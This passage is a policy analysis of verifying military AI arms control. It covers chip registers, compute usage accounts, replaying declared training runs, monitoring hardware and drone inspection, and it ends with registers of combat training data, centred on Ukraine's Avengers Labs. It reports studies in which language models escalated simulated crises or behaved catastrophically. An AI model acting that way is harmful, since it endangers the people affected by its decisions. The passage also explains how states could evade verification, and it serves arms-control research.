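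It would be harder to make up for information that nobody collects. If the US government gave China every record collected under the November rule, Chinese officials would learn a lot about data centres in Johor but not how many chips the Pentagon has. The Chip Security Act would not reveal that number either. It also exempts processors not designed or marketed for AI data centres, which would leave out most of those in drones. The only part of Huizenga's text that deals directly with military AI requires a yearly report on how China's Rocket Force uses it, which the Pentagon would have to write mostly from intelligence.

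Export control also gives chip holders little reason to report honestly. A state that declares its uranium under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep using it in power stations, but a Malaysian data centre that truthfully reports renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company may lose the customer, its next delivery of chips, or both. Reports made under export controls are therefore likely to be least reliable about the holdings that most interest verifiers.

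Some of these existing requirements would carry over to an arms control agreement. Exporters already calculate total processing performance (TPP), so negotiators would not have to invent a unit. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies outside the licensing system to have the information that Commerce might request readily available. The 2023 order also required reports on clusters inside the United States, and it did not need a new act of Congress to do so. These examples modestly support the second premise, that officials can identify and count chips.

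The military exemptions are the most serious gap for the third premise, and governments could widen them without breaking any rule. When a European army rents part of a commercial data centre, the operator has to report the site's energy use. If the army moves the same chips into its own building, the database no longer covers the site that houses them.

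## From chips held to military use

Even if governments closed the military exemptions and a register listed every AI chip at its correct address, two assumptions behind registration would still need testing. The first is that the military AI of concern needs chips in numbers that a register would cover. The second is that verifiers can link the chips to what their owners did with them.

### An account of what the chips did

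A usage account applies the logic of nuclear material accounting to computation. Verifiers work out what the registered chips could have computed in a given period, subtract the work that the operator declares, and ask about the rest:

unexplained use = what the chips could do − declared training − other declared work

Take 10,000 H100s over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the operator achieves 40 per cent of that, the chips could do:

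10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the operator declares training runs that total 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That leaves about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for, or 29 per cent of what the chips could do, which is enough for almost nine runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. The operator may have an innocent explanation. It probably used some chips to answer customers' queries. Engineers also run short experiments before a big run, restart runs that crash, and leave chips idle during repairs.

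Each explanation needs evidence, and customers' prompts are the hardest to check. Verifiers would have to keep a sample of the prompts and rerun them to see whether the answers match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing such records would cost about 0.01 per cent as much as processing them. The harder problem is that the prompts may contain medical data or state secrets. The study is a working paper from the research institute RAND without formal peer review, and it has the same lead author as the nuclear study discussed earlier. It covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

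By the same formula, the 400 chips missing from the balance in the earlier example could perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, just over the treaty's limit. (The earlier figure of 386 chips for a single month assumed faster, 8-bit arithmetic.) Nobody will declare any work for missing chips, so verifiers would have to treat all of that computation as unexplained.

### How much depends on the 40 per cent

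Verifiers can count chips and days, but they have to estimate utilisation, the share of peak speed that the operator achieved. The result depends heavily on that estimate.

| Utilisation | What 10,000 H100s could do in 90 days | Unexplained after declared runs of 2.2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | almost nothing |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

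According to Baker and colleagues, chip utilisation can be anywhere from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have written the software, and about 50 per cent is common for training. Suppose an operator's declared work accounts for 29 per cent of what its chips could do at full utilisation. Verifiers who assume the chips ran at 40 per cent would calculate that work equal to 11 per cent of capacity is undeclared. If the chips actually ran at 29 per cent, the operator has declared everything, but if they ran at 50 per cent, the undeclared share is 21 per cent, almost twice the verifiers' estimate.

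They suggest that verifiers assume high efficiency, so that a cheater can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than expected. Honest operators with less efficient software would then fail the test. The verifiers could help them improve it, but in an agreement between the United States and China that would mean teaching a rival to get more out of its chips.

Power meters could narrow the range, since a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. However, the amount of computation per unit of electricity varies with the number format, the temperature and how much data the chip has to move. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Some developers also have their chips repeat calculations instead of storing the results. If repeats added a third to the work, the chips would perform 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP for declared runs of 2.2 × 10^25,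 which would explain nearly the whole gap in the example without any cheating.

Verifiers can count chips much more precisely than they can measure the work the chips do. For 10,000 chips over 90 days, one percentage point of utilisation is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the work that 400 stolen chips could do equals about 1.6 points. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can discover the theft. If the operator did the same amount of secret work on chips that never left the building, verifiers could detect it from the account only if they knew the utilisation to within a point or two.

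### Replaying a declared run

A usage account also depends on the declared runs being real. An operator who declares 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training but does only 1.5 × 10^25 has the difference free for something else. Shavit's 2023 proposal, mentioned earlier as a source of the idea of a chip directory, was mainly a way to check such declarations. In a summary of it, Curtis and Wyckoff describe roughly these steps:

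1. While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its code and data, and gives the inspectors a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that fixes the content of a file without revealing it.
3. Inspectors pick a snapshot, repeat the declared training from that point, and check that they arrive at the next snapshot.
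4. They also examine a random sample of the chips to make sure that nobody has tampered with them or held back snapshots.

As with missing chips, the verifiers need to check only a random sample. Suppose snapshots divide a run into 1,000 segments and the developer has faked 50 of them. Checking 59 segments gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. For a run of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, repeating 59 segments takes 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifiers would need about 420 H100s of their own for 90 days. If snapshots were ten times as frequent, each segment would be a tenth as long and the verifiers would need only 42 chips, but the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

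A replay may not match exactly, because the order in which chips add numbers affects how they round them. Inspectors therefore have to allow some differences, and a cheat can try to hide among them. Baker and colleagues think the problem is manageable, because in some training experiments these random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. They are less sure about deliberate tricks. A developer could write code that loads a finished result hidden in the training data instead of computing it. A developer could also cover for secret work by inflating the declared total, either by declaring the same run twice or by padding the code with useless calculations that never ran. Baker and colleagues consider the padding harder to detect.

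*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists replay among the methods that require little compute but offer only statistical guarantees. A cryptographic proof that the chips performed the declared computation would be stronger, but producing one still takes a lot of compute.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks. Verifiers must confirm that declared work took place, confirm that it followed the rules, rule out undeclared work at known sites, and rule out undeclared sites. A cheater will exploit whichever task the verifiers do worst, so an excellent system for replaying declared work achieves little if nobody is looking for hidden data centres. They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

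| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Early versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them | Might require replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that chips exchange | Analysis unsolved, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware | Up to one device per chip |
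| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals | Analysis unsolved | Up to one sensor per chip, plus trusted chips for replays |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in private | Could start soon | Relatively low |
| Staff interviews | Verifiers look for inconsistent answers | Could start soon | Relatively low |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Already in use | States already pay for it |

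If the first layer, the security features in existing chips, turned out to be inadequate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is plausible, since researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024 alone. Taps and sensors avoid this expense because engineers can add them to chips already in use, and a state that accepts larger errors could put one sensor on each rack of servers. Research funding has been modest so far. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for work on one family of monitoring devices, less than 3 per cent of what the IAEA spent on nuclear safeguards in 2022.

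The last three layers depend on people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, and a state that wanted to train something similar in secret would have to keep a comparable number quiet. But it could pick a small, loyal team and tell each member very little. Governments could use these layers soon, but nobody can estimate how often they would succeed. The technical layers are more precise but aren't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect them to be open to circumvention until engineers have made substantial progress.

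Researchers had started on some of this engineering by 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device", which would use network taps to record a cluster's traffic for later checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical measurements instead. Its references include an instrumented test bed and a set of recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips, in which some training episodes are hidden inside work declared as serving customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also deals with the physical traces that chips leave as they work. This research is still far from producing a device that two rival armies would both allow in their data centres.

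The gateway paper explicitly sets aside the two questions that matter most for military AI: which workloads an agreement should allow, and whether a declared workload is one of them.

### What a verified run leaves open

Even if verifiers successfully replay a training run and establish which code and data produced a model, the run won't show them whether the model will be put to military use. A model that finds lorries in overhead images could help a transport ministry plan roads or an artillery unit choose targets. The run would be identical in both cases, including every snapshot.

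Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how arms inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles with an identical first stage, the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers who try to work out what a model's weights represent have not yet produced evidence that experts in general would accept.

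Testing the finished model helps only a little. A test can show that a model can draft an attack plan, but a good general-purpose model may also be able to do that, even if its owner never asks it to.

Training data are a better clue to military use. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict large models specialised for military purposes by limiting the use of weapons data. But they also warn that their methods might verify a rule for 90 per cent of a large model's training data without being able to verify it for all of the data, because a developer can add the last few per cent with very little computation. Models are often specialised this way, through a short period of extra training at the end.

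How much any of this matters depends on the system a state has promised not to build, and three examples give very different results.

### A commercial model for command staff

Defence contractors already work with the companies that build the largest models. Help Net Security lists Anduril's partnership with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin's with Meta. The Pentagon's plan for joint command and control uses AI to organise incoming information so that commanders can decide faster.

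Suppose a ministry takes a commercial model with 70 billion weights and trains it further on a billion tokens (fragments of words) of doctrine, orders and old reports. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak can finish this job in about 18 hours. The draft treaty requires registration only for clusters of more than 16, so the ministry's cluster would stay off the register. If the contractor rented the chips from the 10,000-chip site described above, the job would use about 1/73,000 of the site's capacity for the quarter, too little to detect in any usage account.

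Using the model takes more chips than adapting it. If 5,000 officers each used 100,000 tokens a day, counting both questions and answers, the model would need about eight H100s running all day, or 25 if the officers all worked the same eight hours. This assumes two operations per weight per token and 10 per cent utilisation. A cluster of 25 would have to register. Its entry would give an address and a list of serial numbers, much like the entry for a hospital or a bank with its own chatbot.

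The large amount of computation came earlier, when a company trained the original model. A register would list that company's chips, and verifiers might replay the training run, but both would correctly appear as commercial. This system did need registrable compute, as the premise says military AI does, but that helps verifiers little because the army using the model doesn't have to own the chips that trained it. If two states promised to keep language models out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, neither could check the other's compliance by looking at chips.

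### A recognition model for drones

A model that finds armoured vehicles in drone video is far smaller. Suppose it performs 10^11 operations on each frame. Training on a frame takes about three times as much work as looking at it, and the engineers go through a million labelled frames a hundred times:

3 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

Small models often use large chips inefficiently, but even at 10 per cent of peak performance, a single server with eight H100s would finish in about ten and a half hours. A hundred attempts with different settings would take about six weeks.

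None of this would appear in the register, because the server falls below the limit. At the 10,000-chip site, the whole run would use a millionth of a quarter's capacity, which is one 25,000th of the error from misestimating utilisation by one percentage point. Informants would be little help, because such a project might need five engineers, whereas GPT-4 had hundreds of contributors.

The premise about compute doesn't hold for this system. The million labelled frames are the part the engineers would find hard to replace, and a chip register doesn't list them.

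### A classified cluster

The third example is a military laboratory with 10,000 H100s on its own site. If the state declares them, the register will contain the site's address, the chip models, the serial numbers and the links between the chips. Analysts can compare that entry with satellite images and electricity data.

The state will probably not declare what the chips do. Some of the work may be unrelated to AI, such as simulating nuclear warheads or breaking codes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move non-AI work to other kinds of chips, verifiers could develop a separate method for checking it, or they could classify it from the code or the movement of data. A laboratory that won't say what it computes is unlikely to agree to the last two. Verifiers would have to enter zero for declared work and treat the full 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP as unexplained.

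An upper limit is still useful as an early warning. If the register shows that the laboratory has grown from 10,000 chips to 40,000 in two years, its rival knows that the laboratory can now perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is more than the level at which some governments want to give a model extra scrutiny.

States could also change what they promise to match what verifiers can check. Baker and colleagues note that verifying a limit on how many chips each side owns requires no information about how the chips are used, because verifiers would only have to show that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. For example, two armed forces could agree to hold no more than 20,000 H100-equivalents each. An army at its limit could still rent civilian chips, so the parties would have to count long leases toward the limit or cap the number of chips in the whole country.

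### Small models, cheaper training and open weights

The drone example is part of a broader objection to controlling military AI through compute. Curtis and Wyckoff write that small models may be capable of weapons targeting and facial recognition, among other things, and they accept that Shavit's scheme, which monitors only large clusters, would miss such models.

Another part of the objection is that training a given model takes less and less compute. If the compute required falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train in December 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^22 in December 2026. Sixteen H100s using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak would have taken five years to do the original run and now take 68 days to train the same model.

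A state needs no chips for the original training if it starts from a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. In the command-staff example, it would then need a training run of only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP instead of perhaps 10^25. Curtis and Wyckoff acknowledge that Shavit's scheme doesn't cover models that already exist and can't stop anyone from copying a forbidden one.

Supporters of compute registers can reply that the largest efforts still need thousands of chips, and that a register limits their size. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently keep a given ability out of reach, because chips and methods both improve. They would instead use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that others understand what is newly possible and can prepare defences before it spreads.

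The reply is sound for promises about the most capable models, and it would matter a great deal if military advantage came mainly from having the best model. It does not help verify a promise about drones that choose their own targets. Many of the weapons that diplomats want to restrict are narrow applications of AI. Baker and colleagues list military limits among the rules their methods might verify, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

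### Accounting for military compute alone

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, propose keeping accounts of compute only for military AI. Participating states would build tamper-resistant systems to monitor how much compute goes into developing it. This would spare civilian companies the burden and address the complaint that compute rules slow innovation and intrude on privacy.

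Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the amount of compute tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. The proposal depends on this hypothesis, which they say researchers still have to test, and they call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. One such experiment could train the same type of targeting model with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much compute, and measure the effect of each increase.

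The evidence Fujimoto and Benz review on other risks doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. In one set of simulated crises, all five off-the-shelf language models tested tended to escalate. In another, twelve newer models behaved catastrophically in some runs, and better reasoning did not prevent it. These results are worrying, but as Fujimoto and Benz report them, they don't relate the models' behaviour to the compute used in training. The drone example counts against the hypothesis, at least for narrow systems, since an army could field a dangerous weapon with 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

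The account also needs a rule for which compute counts as military. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. The command-staff model is military by that definition, but it isn't clear how much of its training compute to enter. If the account includes only the ministry's extra training, the entry is 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and applying that rule generally would leave the account nearly empty. If it includes the original run, the entry could be 10^25 FLOP or more. A company's whole training effort would then count as military once an army signed a contract, which would bring back the civilian oversight that the proposal is meant to avoid.

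Fujimoto and Benz concede that telling civilian and military AI apart is technically difficult. They compare the problem to the one facing the Biological Weapons Convention, which has gone decades without a formal verification system, partly because most biological research has both civilian and military uses. Their idea might work if limited to dedicated military clusters, which can be identified by their owner, but a state could then move its most sensitive work to a commercial site.

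### Inspecting the weapon instead

An alternative is to examine the finished weapon instead of the chips in data centres. In *AI Verification*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes ways to check whether AI can control a particular function of a machine, such as the decision to fire.

Full access to a weapon's software would settle this, but no army is likely to grant it. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes dividing the weapon into two zones. Inspectors may examine the "verification zone", which contains the parts that matter to the agreement. They stay out of the rest, the "quarantine zone", and assume that it contains AI.

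For a drone that must not fire without human approval, the verification zone would be the subsystem that releases the weapon. An inspector checks that this subsystem contains no AI and then traces where its commands can come from. The drone passes if commands to fire can come only from a part that the inspector has examined and a human controls. It fails if a command to fire can come from the quarantine zone, because an AI might have sent it. Designers could add a checkpoint between the zones, a short piece of code that lets a navigation AI send coordinates but blocks any order to fire, or they could leave out the wire between the zones.

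An easier first check is to open the subsystem and look for AI chips. Mittelsteadt expects this to work best on large drones and vehicles, which need fast processors to react in time. Small drones may be able to run AI on an ordinary processor, so the absence of an AI chip doesn't prove that they lack AI. The check is therefore weakest for the cheap drones that a compute register also misses.

This approach has a big advantage over any register of inputs because it directly tests whether the promise is being kept. It doesn't matter how many chips trained the software, or whether the training data came from an army or a film studio. The approach doesn't work for the command-staff model, because that system has no trigger to trace. It also does little about weapons that a state hides, so inspectors would again need a complete list of what exists.

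Its most serious weakness is that an owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave, as Mittelsteadt acknowledges. To detect this, inspectors would record a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one on their next visit, since even a tiny change produces a different hash. A device on the drone could also send a fresh hash at intervals, or a sensor could detect changes in the faint radiation that electronics emit while running code. Current weapons have none of this equipment, and many don't have subsystems that engineers could separate cleanly.

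Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who held that good verification should expose any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Hidden missile factories take years to build, which gives inspectors and spies many chances to find them. But an army that had prepared a second version of its drone software could install it across the fleet the night before an attack.

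## What a register of military datasets would record

A register of military datasets would cover footage such as the million labelled frames of armoured vehicles used to train the drone software in the earlier example. These frames would be harder to get than the one server needed to train on them. Someone has to film the vehicles, which is difficult for an army that has none and is not fighting an opponent that does. Someone then has to label the images, which can require recognising a howitzer in a blurred thermal image.

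### What the labels reveal

Unlike chips, training data can reveal a model's purpose. To train a recognition model, people usually draw a box around each object in a frame and label it with a category, such as "tank". The model learns to predict the boxes and the categories, and it can report only the categories on its makers' list. An inspector who finds tanks, air-defence launchers and infantry on that list has a good idea of what the finished model is for.

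SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, similarly argues in an analysis of export controls on AI that raw footage reveals little about a developer's plans. Each time developers label the footage, cut it down or add altered copies of useful frames, the dataset reflects their goals more closely.

Labels are less informative when the categories are broad, such as "lorry". A developer could rename "tank" as "class 7", although an inspector with access to the pictures would soon work out what it meant. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so they have no list of categories for an inspector to read.

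Even an honest and precise list of datasets would show only what a weapon can recognise, not whether a human chooses its target, which matters a great deal for treaties on autonomous weapons. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes two common uses of models trained on its combat footage. In the first, a human operator picks the target and the drone steers itself over the final stretch. In the second, the drone flies to a designated area and finds a target without help. A promise to leave target selection to humans would allow the first use and might forbid the second, yet developers can train both drones on the same frames with the same labels.

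### Where an agreement could get at the data

Thomas Reinhold, a researcher on arms control, took the development of military AI apart in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) to see where an agreement could intervene. He distinguishes seven steps of development and four components:

- training data, the examples from which the system learns
- classifiers, the algorithms that sort inputs into categories
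- the model that results from training
- the effector, the part that acts on the world, such as the mechanism that releases a drone's warhead

SIPRI divides development into four broader stages: setting the goals, acquiring and preparing the data, choosing a learning method and classifiers, and training the model until its weights give good results. Data come early, so restricting them could stop a system before anyone builds it. Mittelsteadt's proposal to trace a drone's firing commands concerns the effector, so inspectors can't start until the drone exists.

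Reinhold identifies four ways an agreement could cover data. One is to limit the types of data that states may use, for example by banning datasets of individual soldiers' faces. Such a rule is easy to write, but inspectors would need to see much of a state's data to confirm that it has no such dataset.

States could also monitor the places where armies collect data. This might work at a test range where an army drives captured tanks past its own cameras. It is hardly practical in a war like the one in Ukraine. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield there.

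Regulating data brokers, which gather and sell data, would produce sales records much like those of chip distributors. However, according to SIPRI, many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission datasets. A commissioned dataset leaves a contract, but broker records would not include data that a company produces in-house.

The remaining option is to limit how developers prepare data. It is the most promising of the four because labelling reveals a dataset's purpose and requires workers whom a state would have to hide. However, the workforce can be small. At 30 seconds a frame, four people can label a million frames in a year of full-time work, or about 8,300 hours in total. A state could easily hide them in an office, and an existing recognition model could reduce the work by proposing labels for them to correct.

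### Which datasets are military

Officials could decide which datasets belong in the register based on where the data came from, what they show, and their intended use. Some datasets would be hard to classify this way, but Ukraine's combat footage meets all three criteria, because soldiers collected it, it shows tanks, and it is meant for training drones.

| Dataset | Origin | Content | Intended use | In the register? |
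|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled combat footage | Armed forces | Tanks, infantry | Finding targets | Yes |
| Commercial satellite images | Private company | Mostly civilian, with some bases | Many customers | Only a part that someone labels or selects for a military task |
| Civilian driving footage | Carmakers | Roads and pedestrians | Driver assistance | Only a copy that someone selects for a military vehicle |
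| Simulated battle data | Software | Military | Military training or entertainment | If someone makes or selects them for military AI |
| General web text | Public websites | Almost everything | General chatbots | No |

A dataset's origin is the easiest criterion to check, but a poor way to decide which datasets to register. It would include an army's payroll records and leave out a private company's recordings of submarines. It also fails for simulated data, which have no sensor or place of collection. A games studio's simulated tank battles may be as useful to a drone developer as an army's own simulation.

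Defining military datasets by their content works better, though it includes newspaper archives and museum collections with thousands of pictures of tanks. It also misses data that look entirely civilian. An army that wants a driverless supply lorry can start with footage of ordinary roads, and the content of that footage would stay the same when the army acquired it.

A military dataset is best defined by its intended use, meaning the task that someone collected, labelled or selected it for. An archive of satellite images can stay off the register while a mapping company uses it. If an analyst picks out 50,000 of the images and marks the air-defence launchers, those images become a military dataset, even though the originals are still for sale. SIPRI wrote more broadly in a 2025 policy paper that, as civilian and military technology grow together, states may need to reclassify as "dual-use"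 some things they once considered civilian.

Web text is the hardest case. Suppose a company trains a general model on ten trillion words from the internet, and two years later an army buys the model. If the purchase made the text military, the register would have to include a large part of the internet and every civilian developer that used it. The definition by intended use excludes the web text, because nobody selected it for a military task, but includes the ministry's own doctrine, orders and old reports, which it uses to adapt the model. For the command-staff system, the register would contain the billion tokens of extra training data but omit nearly all the text the model was trained on.

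Intent also has a serious weakness, because the holder knows it best and may lie about it. Officials could use origin and content as warning signs. A company with half a million labelled images of howitzers would have to explain itself, even if it called them research material, while one with half a million hours of road footage would probably not attract attention. The second premise, that officials can identify the input and agree on a count, therefore holds reasonably well for labelled images of weapons and poorly for civilian data that an army has repurposed.

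### Ukraine's combat data

Neither SIPRI's analysis nor the Ukrainian ministry's statements mention an official register of military datasets in any country. Ukraine is still a good test case for what a register might contain, because its government has advertised its data to allies. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised a system on which allies could train their own software. The Straits Times' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* reports that he had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries.

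Ukraine has two platforms for this work. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the US company Palantir. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said at the launch that the Dataroom was starting with visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets such as the Shahed attack drone. Over 100 Ukrainian companies were using it by the time of a later ministry statement (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Foreign companies get access through the other platform, Avengers Labs.

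Avengers Labs centres on a set of 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system. The ministry keeps adding more and says that private companies could hardly build anything comparable. The chips matter much less, because on the assumptions of the earlier drone example, one server with eight H100s could train a model on all 5 million frames in a little over two days.

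Models trained on the frames are already in use. According to the ministry, its detection system in DELTA processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry did not publish the test behind the 70 per cent figure in its statement, so the figure is best read as a claim by the system's owner.

#### Who gets in

The legal basis for access is Resolution 310, which Ukraine's cabinet adopted on 12 March 2026. Companies apply to the ministry, which has 30 days to review a proposal. They must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia, no sanctions against them and no presence in occupied territory. The resolution also allows foreign defence authorities access under a treaty or an access agreement, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the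 law firm Asters.

By September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the Avengers Labs platform, and three of the resulting products were in use at the front, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Britain became the first foreign partner under an agreement of 24 August. Its defence ministry is choosing up to twelve companies, which will get access once Ukraine has completed its export-control procedures. *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), published by Украина.ру, a Russian outlet hostile to Kyiv, names Denmark as another partner, but neither Ukraine nor Denmark has confirmed this.

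The companies train their models in a closed computing environment without ever receiving the frames and, according to Украина.ру, leave with only the weights. Resolution 310 rules out direct access that would let anyone extract or copy the material. To protect soldiers, the ministry also removes identifying details and delays the release of new footage, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

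This arrangement eases one of the main difficulties with registering data, which is that copies leave no trace. If a dataset stays in one closed environment, its keeper can record each company that uses it. The record would not be complete, however. Livingstone notes that Ukraine had previously shared combat-derived training data with allies, and Antoniuk describes an agreement in April to give German partners information from DELTA, so copies of some of this data may already be outside the platform.

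#### What the platform logs

Each access agreement must set out a procedure for monitoring compliance, according to Asters. It must also cover the territory and period of use, confidentiality, liability and whether the company may bring in subcontractors. Officials with a file of these agreements could see who may use the data, where and for how long.

It is less clear what the platform records about actual use. The ministry's statements don't mention logs, and Asters does not describe the monitoring procedure in detail. A closed environment could log every training run, including the frames used, the company responsible and a fingerprint of the resulting weights. Such a log would nearly be a register of models trained on military data, although only Ukraine would have it.

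Ukraine may also learn about some of the models through licensing. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report, says that companies use the data for free but must license any software they develop with it to the Ukrainian army. To enforce this requirement, the army needs to know what the companies have built.

### The fields of an entry

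Reinhold's points of access imply some of the fields a register would need. Monitoring collection sites requires a record of where the data came from, limiting types of data requires a record of the data's type, limiting preparation requires a record of the labels, and regulating brokers requires a record of transfers. The intended task follows from SIPRI's discussion of how to classify data for export. The holder, the volume and the list of models trained on the data are extrapolations from the chip register. The list of models also has some support from a proposal relayed by Help Net Security, under which states would agree on how to share training data, logs and model weights for inspection.

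| Field | Basis | What an entry for Avengers Labs might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Extrapolation from chips | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| Sensor and place of collection | Reinhold | Daylight and infrared cameras, mostly on drones, at the front |
| Kind and volume | Kind from Reinhold, volume from chips | 5 million labelled frames, plus other sensor data |
| Label categories | Reinhold | Tanks, artillery, air defence, infantry, drones |
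| Intended task | SIPRI | Finding targets and steering drones towards them |
| Transfers | Reinhold | Access for over 30 Ukrainian companies and up to 12 British ones, without downloads |
| Models trained | Extrapolation from chips | The detection system in DELTA and at least three other products |

Most of these fields could be filled in from public statements, which is encouraging, but several are harder than they look.

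The holder is fairly clear for Avengers Labs but less so for the Dataroom. Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data* lists the defence ministry, the digital ministry and the armed forces among the bodies that helped create the Dataroom, and Palantir supplies the software. Украина.ру describes Avengers Labs as connected to the Dataroom's storage. If that is right, the two entries might cover some of the same frames, and adding them up would count those frames twice. An entry should therefore name the body that can grant or refuse access, and list any overlapping datasets.

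A dataset's measured volume depends heavily on the unit. At 30 frames a second, five million labelled frames make only 46 hours of continuous video. Ukraine has also gathered millions of hours of drone footage, and just one million hours would contain about 108 billion frames, so the labelled set is less than one 20,000th of that archive. For training a recognition model, it may still be more useful than all the rest, because people have already marked what matters. A register should therefore count labelled frames separately from raw footage, and perhaps count labelled objects too, since one frame can show a single tank or a whole column.

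Украина.ру puts the number of labelled frames at five million in one place and six million in another. That could be a mistake, or the ministry may have added footage since the summer. A register entry for a growing dataset is out of date within days, so it would need a date and a version number, and the holder could attach a commitment (a fingerprint of the files) to each version.

Officials would also have to set a minimum size above which datasets must be registered. A threshold of 100,000 labelled frames would exempt many university projects. But a holder could stay below it by dividing 5 million frames into 51 files, and would lose almost no efficiency, unlike someone who splits a cluster of chips. The threshold would therefore have to apply to the total number of labelled frames that one holder has for the same task.

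The intended task can change after the entry is written. The agreement with Britain emphasises drones that keep working when they lose contact with their operators. But the first technology from it, Antoniuk reports, should protect a British base from protesters and people trying to gather intelligence, and British authorities have mentioned airports, prisons and railways as later uses. One of the projects turns fibre-optic cables into sensors, according to Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence. Images of tanks would not help much with that, so the project presumably uses other recordings, which an entry that said only "5 million frames for drone targeting" would leave out.

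A rival would like to know where the footage was collected, because images from one region may not help a model much in another. But precise coordinates could endanger the soldiers who filmed it. The ministry's decision to anonymise and delay the data suggests that an entry could name a region and a season at most.

Ukraine would learn something from a register only if Russia filled in the same fields. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Russia's defence ministry is developing its own platform for training military models on combat data, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. A rival cannot tell from the number of participants which targets the models can recognise.

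### When training data need an export licence

Export controls come closer than any other existing rules to tracking military datasets across borders. SIPRI explains that training data can fall under them as "software" or "technology". Both terms come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states agree on common control lists. The Arrangement's munitions list covers software in entry ML21 and technology in entry ML22.

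"Technology" means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can include technical data such as blueprints, tables and models, so it could conceivably cover a training set. But the control applies only if the information is "required" for a controlled item to reach its controlled performance or function. For software, the usual test is whether it was "specially designed or modified" for such an item.

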